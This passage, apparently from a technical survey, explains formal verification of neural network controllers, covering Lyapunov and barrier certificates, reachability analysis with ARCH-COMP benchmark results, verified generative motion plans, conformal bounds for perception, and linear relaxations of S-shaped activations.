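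Li and colleagues solve this by proving only that V falls wherever it is between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, typically about 0.01 and 0.99. For a box-shaped domain, the condition at each state becomes "V falls, or V < c₁, or V > c₂". They also have to show that the motion points inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the side of the box, since the system could otherwise escape into states that the proof doesn't cover. Together, these conditions guarantee that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ enters the core, where V ≤ c₁, in finite time and stays there, but not that it reaches the equilibrium.

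The verifier adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It raises c₁ just enough to exclude a violation near the core, and lowers c₂ if the violation is near the outer edge. The boxes it has already proved remain valid because narrowing the band only removes states from the claim. Earlier methods reran the whole proof for each threshold they tried.

In every system where Li and colleagues completed a proof, the core took up less than 0.1% of the region's volume. Its share of the region's width can be much larger, though. The cart-pole system has four dimensions and its core takes up 0.003% of the volume, so if the core has the same shape as the full region, it is about 7% as wide in each direction. An engineer who needs the pole to settle within one degree should check the core's width.

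### From two dimensions to twelve

Li and colleagues grade their results by three kinds of check. The strongest is a formal proof that the inequalities hold at every state in the band. The next, labelled "empirical", is a strong gradient attack that finds no violation. The weakest is a simulation in which random trajectories converge. In the table, "region" is the average volume over five training runs, and "earlier" is the best average among three previous methods.

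| System | State variables | Region | Earlier | Strongest check passed | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 58 | 20 | proof | 3.9 s | 10.9 h |
| Double integrator | 2 | 303 | 130 | proof | 3.0 s | 6 min |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | proof | 3.6 s | 25 min |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | 306 | proof | 3.9 s | 28 min |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 122 | 24 | proof | 3.8 s | 1.9 min |
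| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 74 | 15 | proof | 3.7 s | 2.4 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | proof | 21 h | no answer |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 19,100 | 50 | attack | – | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | 45 | attack | 58 h, for a weaker claim | – |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | none | attack | – | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | none | trajectories | – | – |

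The paper summarises the gain in volume as between 5 and 150,000 times, but for the double integrator it is only 2.3 times. The largest gain is for the planar quadrotor, which has six dimensions, so a region with 150,000 times the volume is only about seven times as wide in each direction. An attack found no violations in the full quadrotor region, but the region has not been proved. The earlier methods also worked with discrete-time versions of the systems, so the comparison isn't exact.

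On the two-dimensional systems, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times faster than dReal, the δ-complete solver. But going from two state variables to four raised its verification time from four seconds to 21 hours. With six, Li and colleagues proved only that a planar quadrotor that starts in the set V ≤ 0.2 stays in it, not that it ever settles. This proof took 58 hours, even though it only required checking the thin band where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. They attribute the difficulty to loose bounds on the products in the derivative condition.

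These experiments also show how much the weaker checks can miss. After the preparatory stage alone, the controllers for the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor passed the trajectory check and failed the attack in every run. Even when training has removed every violation that the attack can find, small ones may remain near c₁ and c₂. The verifier searches for these inside individual boxes, where they are easier to find than in the full domain.

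For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 3 in a million for starting states drawn in the same way. But longer attacks kept finding states where V rises, even after prolonged retraining. Until V is repaired, it proves nothing about the controller. The drone won't necessarily crash from those states, since a good controller can have a faulty certificate.

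### Larger networks for barriers

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies linear bounds to control barrier functions. The method bounds the network's gradient layer by layer, replaces the plant's equations with a linear approximation plus a guaranteed error, and combines the results into one linear inequality. It divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. If the check on a simplex is inconclusive, the method splits it along its longest edge. With boxes, it would be harder to choose which side to split, because the inequality usually depends on several state variables at once.

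The benchmarks include several two-dimensional systems and a four-dimensional cart-pole. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, the proofs took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, over 300 times as long. A third network of that size took 25 seconds, and one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds. dReal timed out on both. The hardest problem, evidently the cart-pole, took 36 minutes and used about 3 million regions on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card.

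The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check has no condition for the outer edge of the modelled state space. If the certified set reaches that edge, for instance at the largest pole angle in the model, the state could leave through it.

### Barriers with kinks

All the barriers in those experiments use tanh, which is smooth. A barrier h built from ReLUs has kinks, where ∇h is undefined. The software by Vertovec and colleagues allows the derivative of a ReLU to be anything from 0 to 1 when its input can have either sign. This is cautious, but the range doesn't narrow as the region shrinks, so the software may never settle a region that contains a kink.

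At a kink, the formulas on both sides need to be checked. Consider b(x, y) = y − |x|, which is positive above a V-shaped line. Suppose the state is at the tip of the V and moves left at speed 1. The right-hand formula, y − x, increases along this motion. But the state is moving into the left-hand side, where the barrier is y + x and decreases, so the state leaves the safe set.

Where two formulas for a barrier meet, requiring that neither one decrease is too strict. For example, b(x, y) = y + |x| equals y − x on the left and y + x on the right, and its safe set is the area above an upside-down V. A state that starts at the tip and moves right at speed 1 and down at speed 0.5 stays safe, because b rises at a rate of 0.5. The requirement would still rule out this motion, because y − x falls at a rate of 1.5.

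In 2023, Zhang, Wu and colleagues worked out exact conditions for ReLU barriers. At every point on the boundary where linear pieces meet, some permitted control must keep the motion in one of those pieces without the barrier falling there. These conditions reject the first example and accept the second. *SEEV* (2024), by Zhang, Qin and colleagues, made them much faster to check. Its program looks only at the pieces that touch the boundary b = 0, since the system has to cross it to become unsafe. It finds one such piece on a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then finds its neighbours by switching one ReLU at a time. For each piece and each place where pieces meet, it tries a simple sufficient test before the full condition.

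This took 22 seconds for an eight-dimensional system and a barrier with four layers of 16 ReLUs, while the 2023 method, dReal and the solver Z3 each took more than three hours. It took 60 seconds for a six-dimensional spacecraft and four layers of 8 ReLUs, compared with 299 seconds for the 2023 method. These networks are much smaller than the tanh barriers. If the plant's equations are linear, checking each piece may require only a linear program, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Checking the full conditions sometimes requires dReal, and the result is then exact only up to dReal's tolerance δ.

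The number of pieces largely determines how much computation verification takes, so during training Zhang and colleagues also penalise barriers with many pieces along the boundary. With the strongest penalty, the spacecraft barrier went from 6,371 boundary pieces to 627 and still covered the same share of the safe region.

### What a range of masses would cost

In every completed proof that Li and colleagues or Vertovec and colleagues report, each plant parameter has a single fixed value. Both teams use a 1 kg cart and a 0.1 kg pole, so a user with a heavier pole would need a new proof.

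The closest these methods come to covering every parameter value is a theorem about disturbances in the tutorial by Li and colleagues. It adds a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, to the inputs of the inequality, and the verifier checks every pair of state x and disturbance w in a larger box. Because w may change at every step, the theorem also covers an unknown quantity that stays constant, such as the difference between the real mass and the assumed one. But it guarantees only that the state stays in a certain region, not that it converges.

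Convergence may not be possible when a parameter changes. The 12-dimensional quadrotor has a mass of 0.486 kg, and at the equilibrium the policy outputs exactly the thrust needed to hold it up. If the drone were 10% heavier, it would accelerate downwards from its hover at about 0.9 m/s². The hover would no longer be an equilibrium, so no Lyapunov function could prove that the drone settles there. Li and colleagues found that some earlier published controllers also fail to make the target an equilibrium, including one for the double integrator that applies a force of 0.37 at the target, where the force should be zero. A pendulum is easier because it balances upright with no torque, whatever its mass.

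Even where one certificate works for every value, each parameter adds a dimension to the region the verifier must divide. The 3 million regions in the hardest barrier proof correspond to about 40 divisions along each of four axes. If the pole's mass needed equally fine division, the 36-minute proof would take about a day, and adding the pole's length would bring it to about 40 days. A narrow range might need only two or three divisions, which would double or triple the time, so a proof covering a few per cent of manufacturing variation is much more realistic than one covering every cart-pole.

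## Reachable sets for neural control loops, from benchmarks to generative planners

Control envelopes and certificates take work to find, and for many neural controllers nobody has found one. Reachability analysis doesn't require either. It starts from a box of initial states and computes, for each later moment, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. If none of these sets touches the unsafe states, the controller is safe from every starting point in the box. This proof covers only the period computed, usually a few seconds of simulated time, whereas an envelope or a barrier function can cover unlimited time.

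### How the sets grow

In most of the problems below, the network reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between. A reachability tool handles one interval like this:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the system could be in when the network reads its inputs.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set.
3. Follow the plant's equations of motion until the next reading, for every state in the set and every output within the bounds. The result must also cover all the moments in between.
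4. Compare the result with the unsafe states.
5. Use the set at the end of the interval as the start of the next one.

Each set is an over-approximation. The impossible states in it become starting states for the next interval, so errors build on earlier errors.

For example, suppose a robot is x metres to the right of a line it should follow. At each step its network outputs a correction u, and the new offset is x + u. The network has two ReLUs and computes

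u = −½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x),

which equals −x/2. The true offset therefore halves at every step.

The simplest way to represent the set is as an interval. If x is between −1 and 1, each ReLU is between 0 and 1, so u is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the new offset between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper end combines an offset of 1 with a correction of +0.5, but at an offset of 1 the network outputs −0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence of u on x, so the interval grows by half at every step.

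Linear relaxation keeps track of how u depends on x. If the lower line for each ReLU has slope ½, u lies between −x/2 − 0.25 and −x/2 + 0.25. Part of x then cancels in the sum x + u, so the new offset is within 0.25 of x/2 and lies between −0.75 and 0.75.

| Step | True offset | Intervals | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.56 |
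| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 | ±0.42 |

If there is a wall 2 m from the line, the interval method can't prove after two steps that the robot misses it, even though the robot never gets further from the line than it started. As in the thermostat example, splitting the initial interval at 0 would make the relaxation exact.

With two state variables, a box can lose information even if the tool knows the network's output exactly. Suppose that at every step the closed loop turns the state through 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%:

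x′ = 0.6(x − y) and y′ = 0.6(x + y).

If x and y both start between −1 and 1, the true set after one step is a smaller square, rotated 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around it reaches ±1.2 and has twice the square's area. Repeating the calculation from that box gives ±1.44 after two steps and ±1.73 after three. But substituting one step into the other gives x″ = −0.72y and y″ = 0.72x, so the true set after two steps is an upright square that reaches only ±0.72. A tool that treats the two steps as a single formula computes this set exactly.

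Reachability tools therefore either combine several steps or use shapes that can tilt and bend. A zonotope, for instance, is a centre plus a sum of line segments in chosen directions, and a Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the error. Both represent how the variables depend on each other, but they take longer to compute than boxes.

### Twelve benchmark problems

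The main comparison of these tools is the neural network category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" that publishes results without ranking them. Five tools took part in 2025: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). All but NNV returned in 2026 and attempted the same 12 problems on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

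The table shows the 2026 results. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 units, and a dash means the report doesn't give the size. The times cover only the tools that reached the stated result.

| Problem | State variables | Network | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe gap | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | proved by four tools | 0.1–3.2 s |
| Cart with rotating arm (TORA): stay in a box | 4 | 3 ReLU layers | 20 s | proved by three | 2.9–66 s |
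| TORA: reach a target, two controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s | proved by four | 0.04–7.1 s |
| Unicycle model of a car: reach a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | proved by three | 7–11 s |
| Aircraft advisories (VerticalCAS) | 3, plus the last advisory | nine of 5 × 20 | 10 s | depends on the descent rate | under 0.4 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 1 s | proved by three | 0.6–4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | – | 1 s | proved by two | 67–825 s |
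| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | – | 0.4 s | violated | 0.4–5.6 s |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 2 s | violated | 1.9–6.8 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | proved by three | 3.2–7.2 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | proved by two | 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved by two | 135–412 s |
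| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved by four | 2.3–33 s |
| Spacecraft docking: speed limit | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | open | – |
| Cart-pole: balance after 8 s | 4 | – | 10 s | open | – |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, but no tool could verify the four-variable cart-pole for the full set of initial states. The quadrotor's network acts 50 times in 5 seconds, while the cart-pole's acts 500 times in 10 seconds. The sets can grow with each action, and at the end the cart-pole's position, angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero. CORA succeeded on the cart-pole only after shrinking the initial box to 40% of its width in each direction, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the volume.

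Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The spacecraft's speed may be at most 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. The size of the initial box probably matters too. At the closest corner, where both coordinates are 70, the limit is 0.403 and the initial speed can reach 0.396, so an over-approximation error of 2% can make the result inconclusive. JuliaReach proved the property in about 7 seconds when it halved the range of initial velocities, which raises the margin at that corner to about 0.2.

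How a tool represents sets can matter more than how finely it divides them. CROWN-Reach, which combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant, split the quadrotor's box of initial states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. CORA, which uses a curved kind of zonotope, was about 100 times faster. JuliaReach couldn't prove the property for the full box, but it did for a box 100 times narrower in each of six directions, which has a trillionth of the volume.

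Training made a similar difference. The organisers included two controllers for the navigation robot, which has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. They trained one on individual states and the other on whole sets of states, so that its output would vary less across each set. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, and JuliaReach and immrax verified only the second. An engineer who can retrain the network may therefore gain more from retraining than from a better verifier.

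Finding violations was quick. JuliaReach started the airplane with every uncertain coordinate at its highest value, and the airplane broke its limits within seven control periods. Starting from the same corner also revealed a violation in the double pendulum with the "more robust" controller, which has a stricter requirement than the other controller. The same kind of test found the fault in the braking car. CORA also runs simulations to look for violations, then repeats the failing run with set-based bounds, because rounding in an ordinary simulation could produce a false alarm.

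The returning tools proved essentially the same properties in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster, with its proof for the double pendulum taking 14 minutes, down from 40, after its developers reorganised its Taylor model software. The networks remain small, with at most five hidden layers and about a thousand units. Verifiers that check networks on their own now handle more than 100 million parameters, so the difficulty evidently comes from the control loop.

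### Constants that could have been parameters

All 12 problems fix the plant's masses, lengths and other constants at single values. The single pendulum, for example, has a mass of 0.5, a length of 0.5 and no friction. A proof for that pendulum covers every initial state in the box, but it does not cover a pendulum with a mass of 0.51.

Two problems come closer to covering a range of plants. The unicycle's acceleration includes an unknown disturbance w of at most 0.0001, which is tiny compared with its initial speed of about 1.5. JuliaReach treats w as an unknown constant by adding it as a state variable whose rate of change is zero, and its range becomes another dimension of the initial box. This is narrower than allowing a disturbance that changes over time, but it is exactly how one would include an unknown parameter.

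The same technique should work for a pendulum's mass, although, as with certificates, each new range multiplies the computation. CROWN-Reach split the initial box of the double pendulum into 225 pieces and took 67 seconds. Splitting a range of masses into three would increase the time to over three minutes, and also splitting the ranges of length and friction into three would increase it to about half an hour.

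The other problem with a varying quantity is VerticalCAS, a closed-loop version of the ACAS X vertical advisories in which the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The aircraft starts about 130 ft above an intruder, descends towards it at one of four rates, and must stay more than 100 ft away vertically for ten seconds. The requirement covers every sequence of pilot choices, but the tools simplified it by using a fixed rule to select the acceleration at each step, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

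| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

At 22.5 ft/s the verdict depends on how the pilot responds, so a proof that assumes the middle response would be misleading. Even the stricter rule doesn't cover every pilot, since an acceleration that looks worse now might lead the network to give better advice a second later. The encounter begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the check ends after ten, so a violation isn't a near-collision and the aircraft still have 15 seconds to correct it.

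The time between the network's readings is another constant that can change the verdict. The tool immrax can't model a network that holds its output, so it assumes that the network responds continuously. Under that assumption, it found that the single pendulum enters its safe range too late from one corner of the initial box. The other tools proved that the pendulum arrives in time when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be right, because they describe different systems. (For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but describe it as a proof in the text.)

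### Working backwards from the goal

Over-approximation errors grow with the number of steps, so one way to reduce them is to compute fewer steps in a row. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes most of the steps forwards from the initial states and the last few backwards from the goal or the unsafe states. The proof succeeds if the forward set lies inside the backward set computed from the goal, or, for safety, if it doesn't overlap the backward set computed from the unsafe states.

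Suppose the robot that halves its offset at each step has to get within 0.1 m of the line. It gets there in one step from any offset up to 0.2 m, and in two steps from any offset up to 0.4 m. A forward computation can therefore stop two steps early, once its upper bound on the offset is 0.4 m or less.

The two kinds of property need different backward sets:

- To prove that the system reaches the goal, the backward set may contain only states from which the system is certain to arrive. The forward set must lie entirely inside it, so the backward set has to be an under-approximation.
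- To prove that the system avoids the unsafe states, the backward set must contain every state from which the system might enter them. The forward set must not touch it, so an over-approximation is the safe choice.

Running a neural network backwards is hard because the previous state could be anywhere in the operating range, which makes the bounds on the network looser than in a forward step, where the state is known to lie in a small box. Akinwande and colleagues start with the whole range and solve an optimisation problem for the smallest and largest value of each variable from which the next state could be in the target. They then repeat the calculation up to ten times, each time on the smaller range defined by these values, where the bounds are tighter. On an attitude control problem, this reduced the volume of the set by a factor of about 200.

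Their most successful method for the under-approximation samples points from the over-approximation, keeps those that certainly lead to the target, and fits a large box inside the convex hull of these points. The box is only a guess, because untested points in it might miss the target. A forward reachability computation then has to prove that every point in the box leads there.

Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on versions of three ARCH-COMP problems, with newly trained networks of three sizes. The table shows the times in seconds for the medium networks. Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

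| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 20 steps | 2.2 | 10 | 6.6 | 17 |
| Unicycle, 50 steps | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control, 10 steps | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

FABRIC helped on the unicycle, which has the longest chain of steps. For the largest network, with 1,000 units, each FABRIC run was more than seven times faster than forward analysis, and the two runs together were 3.7 times faster. On the other two problems, checking both properties took longer than forward analysis alone. Proving only that the attitude controller avoids the unsafe states would still take about 40% less time.

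The baseline in this comparison is a precise but slow forward method from the same research group. The ARCH-COMP tools verified the competition's version of the unicycle in about ten seconds, although with a different network and goal, so it isn't clear that FABRIC would beat them. FABRIC also works in discrete time, so its proofs don't cover what the car does between steps.

### What a high average can hide

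Engineers usually judge a learned policy by its average return, which is the total reward per run, averaged over many runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which looks for an input that makes the system fail. Average return is a weaker check than either because it can be high even when some of the tested runs fail. For example, if 99% of starting states earn 100 points and the rest earn nothing, the average is 99.

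Cyranka, Church and Lessard found this problem in simple reinforcement learning benchmarks in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023). Controllers with a high average return still had many persistent low-return solutions, in which the system settles into bad behaviour and doesn't recover. They used computer-assisted proofs to show that such solutions exist and that some are periodic orbits. A pendulum in such an orbit could swing past its target repeatedly without stopping there.

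Sets can be used to prove this kind of failure as well as safety. Suppose one step of the closed loop takes every state in some set S back into S, and S doesn't include the goal. Then every run that starts in S stays there and never reaches the goal. A simulation can only suggest this, because it has to stop at some point, and a run that looks stuck might escape later.

A forward reachability proof would also reveal the problem if the requirement includes reaching the goal by a deadline, as in the cart-pole benchmark, where the pole must be balanced from the eighth second onwards. If the requirement is only to stay within safe limits, a controller that circles its target forever can pass.

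### Verifying the plans of a planner that is too large to verify

A generative motion planner is a large neural network that proposes a path for a robot. Some are diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a path. Others are vision-language models, which suggest waypoints from an image and a written instruction. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reports that these planners often have millions of parameters, while reachability tools for neural controllers handle a few hundred neurons.

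Nath and colleagues treat each plan as a fixed list of points. They verify the tracking controller, a network of at most 100 neurons that steers the robot along those points, rather than the much larger planner. The controller's inputs are the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points, so it only has to correct local errors and needs no information about the wider task. One controller works for many plans. Training runs the robot in a simulator for several steps and penalises distance from the plan and any state or control outside its limits.

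The tracking controller also handles plans that the robot can't follow exactly. Joining a vision-language model's waypoints with straight lines produces sharp corners that no quadcopter can fly. The robot will cut or overshoot these corners, so the proof has to cover the path it actually takes.

To check one plan, Nath and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They fix the plan and choose a box of initial states and a limit on the disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind.
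2. They write the whole run, often hundreds of steps, as one long formula in which the tracking controller and the plant alternate.
3. They use the linear bounds behind α,β-CROWN to enclose the state at every step between linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances. Since all the steps are in one formula, they don't have to replace the set with a new box after each step.
4. They accept the plan if every set lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the goal.

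They repeat this offline for many plans and store the ones that pass in a library. When the robot is running, it uses these verified plans to imitate the original planner's choices as closely as they allow. The approach works for systems as complex as a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The neural certificates for a 12-variable quadrotor in the previous section had no complete proof, but they were meant to show that the drone settles from anywhere in a large region. That is much harder to prove than that it stays near one known path for a limited time.

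The resulting theorem covers every initial state in the box and every permitted sequence of disturbances, for one plan at a time. It holds however the plan was produced, so even a badly trained planner can't put an unsafe plan into the library. A poor planner would produce fewer plans that pass. But someone has to supply the safe region. If a vision-language model overlooks a chair, the check still rejects any plan that goes through it, as long as the chair is on the map of the room. If the map omits the chair too, the proof doesn't rule out a collision with it. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are right and that the robot begins inside the box for the plan it follows.

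Random simulation is a simpler way to check a plan, but Nath and colleagues note that it gives only probabilistic results and that the number of samples it needs grows quickly with the length of the run. By the rule of three, even a million runs without a failure would support only a failure rate below about 3 in a million, for disturbances drawn at random. As in the airship study, random gusts rarely combine in the most harmful way. If each gust is equally likely to push left or right, the chance that 100 gusts all push left is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But a steady wind keeps pushing the same way, and the reachable set includes the states that result.

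A learned barrier function can also be used to correct the planner's output. For robots with nonlinear dynamics, Nath and colleagues describe such barriers as only a heuristic way to encourage safety. A guarantee would require proving the barrier's inequalities, as in the previous section.

### Cameras, lidar and 95% confidence

All the proofs so far assume that the controller knows the state, or that the error in its estimate has a known limit. A controller that uses a camera or lidar has to estimate the state with a perception network. Proving something about that network for every input would require a mathematical description of every image the camera could take, in all weather and lighting and with any dirt on the lens, and nobody has one.

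Statistical-symbolic verification, which researchers applied to camera and lidar control in December 2025, replaces this part of the proof with a statistical bound. It treats the perception network's output as the true state plus an error. Conformal prediction, a general method for bounding a predictor's errors, gives a limit on that error at a stated confidence. A reachability tool then proves that the system is safe for every error within the limit.

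Conformal prediction needs only a set of examples for which the true state is known. With 99 examples, the limit is the 95th smallest perception error. If a new example comes from the same source, so that all orders of the 100 examples are equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error is within the limit if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. The argument doesn't depend on how the perception network works or how its errors are distributed.

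For the robot that follows a line, let e be the error in its estimate of the offset x. Its correction is −(x + e)/2, so the new offset is x/2 − e/2. Suppose the error is at most 0.2 m in either direction. If the robot starts with an offset between −1 and 1 m, it is within 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 m of the line after one, two and three corrections, and its offset never exceeds 1 m after that. These bounds hold for every initial offset in the range and every sequence of errors up to 0.2 m.

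The complete argument therefore has parts of two kinds.

| Part of the claim | How it is supported |
|---|---|
| For every initial state in the box | proof |
| For every sequence of perception errors within the limit | proof |
| For every moment up to the end of the time covered | proof |
| For every image, the perception error is within the limit | replaced by "with 95% confidence" |

If each example is a single image, the 95% confidence applies to each image separately. A run with 50 images has 50 chances to exceed the limit, and at 5% each, the risks add up to 250%, which is useless as a bound. Adding up the risks gives 95% confidence for the whole run only if each image's risk is at most 0.1%. This takes at least 999 examples, and with exactly 999 the limit is the largest error among them.

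Alternatively, each example can be a whole run, represented by its largest error. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these errors bounds the error on every image in a new run with 95% confidence. This holds only if the new run's initial state is drawn in the same way as in the earlier runs and the controller is the same. A different controller would take the robot to different places, where the camera would see different things.

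This condition also weakens the first line of the table. Suppose the robot starts facing a low sun in 4% of runs, and the perception error exceeds the limit in all of them. The limit can still hold in the other 96%, so the 95% claim is still correct. The proof covers every initial state only if the errors stay within the limit. It doesn't follow that each initial state is safe with 95% confidence, because the 95% is an average over the runs. Calculating a separate limit for each region of the state space makes the claim more specific, but every region then needs its own examples.

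Nath and colleagues chose not to use conformal prediction, objecting that feedback often breaks its assumption that new data resemble the old. Adaptive versions of the method relax the assumption, but they guarantee only that the limit holds often enough on average over a long period. All the errors could still fall within a short stretch, such as one foggy morning. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that stops when it bumps into something, but it is less reassuring for a car.

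## Smoothness, inflection points and depth: where the assumptions fail

The active corner method needs a path whose slope varies continuously, and it is practical only if the path has few inflection points. Neural network verifiers also rely on inflection points, but they use those of each activation function rather than those of the function the whole network computes. A single tanh unit has one inflection point, while a network of twenty tanh units in ten layers can have more than a thousand.

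### Chords and tangents

An S-shaped activation, such as tanh or the sigmoid, is bounded and never decreases. It bends upward to the left of its inflection point (zero for tanh and the sigmoid) and downward to the right. If a unit's input lies between l and u, a linear relaxation bounds the curve over that interval with one line above and one below. Each line can be the chord joining the curve's endpoints on that interval or a tangent to the curve.

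In most cases, the signs of l and u determine whether a chord or tangent bounds the curve from above or below, as König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*. If both are positive, the curve only bends downward, so the chord lies below it and every tangent lies above. If both are negative, the chord lies above and every tangent below. If the interval contains zero, either kind of line may cross the curve.

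On the interval from −1 to 2, the chord of tanh joins (−1, −0.762) to (2, 0.964) and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the function. At z = 1 the chord is at 0.389, below tanh 1 = 0.762, and at z = −0.9 it is at −0.704, above tanh(−0.9) = −0.716.

The usual rule for the upper line starts from the left end of the curve. It finds the point τ to the right of zero where the tangent passes back through that end:

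tanh′(τ) = (tanh τ − tanh(−1)) / (τ + 1).

The solution is τ ≈ 0.458, where the slope is about 0.816. Because this point is inside the interval, the tangent there is the upper line. (If τ were greater than u, the chord would be the upper line.) The lower line is the mirror image. It passes through the right end of the curve and touches it at z ≈ −0.770, with a slope of about 0.582. After rounding outwards, so that both lines stay valid, the result is

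0.5816z − 0.1992 ≤ tanh z ≤ 0.8162z + 0.0547 for every z from −1 to 2.

The rule depends on the curve having only one inflection point, because that guarantees exactly one such τ. A curve with more inflection points could have several tangents through its left end, and some of them could cross the curve elsewhere.

### Checking a line at four points

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the S shape to check these lines with little computation. The paper's system, PANDA, lets a company prove that its network is robust around a given input without revealing the weights. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. Searching for τ inside such a proof would take a lot of computation, so PANDA finds the lines beforehand and proves only that they are valid.

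The gap between a line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope. The slope of tanh rises until zero and falls afterwards, so it takes any given value at most twice. This leaves at most four points to check, including the two ends. The table shows this check for the upper line found above.

| z | Reason for checking | Upper line | tanh z | Gap |
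|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | left end | −0.7615 | −0.7616 | 0.0001 |
| −0.458 | equal slopes | −0.3194 | −0.4287 | 0.109 |
| 0.458 | equal slopes | 0.4288 | 0.4287 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | right end | 1.6871 | 0.9640 | 0.723 |

No gap is negative, so the line is at or above the curve at every point between −1 and 2. This check and the bound on transition points both rely on the fact that a curve with k inflection points has a given slope at most k + 1 times. The check applies this fact to the slope of the line, and the bound applies it to the slope of an edge of the vehicle.

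In PANDA, Zhong and colleagues replace the case distinction with conditions that have the same form in every case. Stating which of the equal-slope points lie inside the interval would leak information about l and u, which depend on the secret weights. The new conditions reject some valid lines, but accept every line that the usual rule produces.

Computing bounds takes only slightly longer with S-shaped activations than with ReLUs. On an image classifier with 2.9 million parameters, the ordinary calculation took 0.44 seconds with ReLUs, 0.47 with sigmoids and 0.46 with tanh. The cryptographic proof took 226 seconds with ReLUs and about 330 with sigmoids or tanh. The proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers, and only experiments support the claim that the rounding is harmless. The implementation that Zhong and colleagues timed also left out the part that hides the weights.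 They expect that part to add a small constant factor.

The upper line above is valid but loose, missing the curve by 0.72 at z = 2. Every tangent at a point between 0.458 and 2 is also valid, and the best choice depends on how later layers use the output. König and colleagues used an optimiser to tune the search for these points to each problem, which improved the lower bound on the network's output by 25% on average. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) derives a formula that gives the height of a sigmoid's tangent directly from its slope, so gradient steps can rotate the lines for all units at once.

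### The derivative has more bends

A barrier proof has to bound the rate at which the barrier changes, and that rate contains the derivative of every activation in the network. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh² z, a bell-shaped curve that bends upward on both sides and downward in the middle. Vertovec and colleagues show that its inflection points are at ±arctanh(1/√3), or about ±0.658. The sigmoid's derivative has them at about ±1.317. An interval such as −1 to 2 contains both inflection points of the tanh derivative, so the rule for a curve with one inflection point doesn't apply. In a deep network, the gradient is a product with one such factor per layer, so the verifier has to relax the products too.

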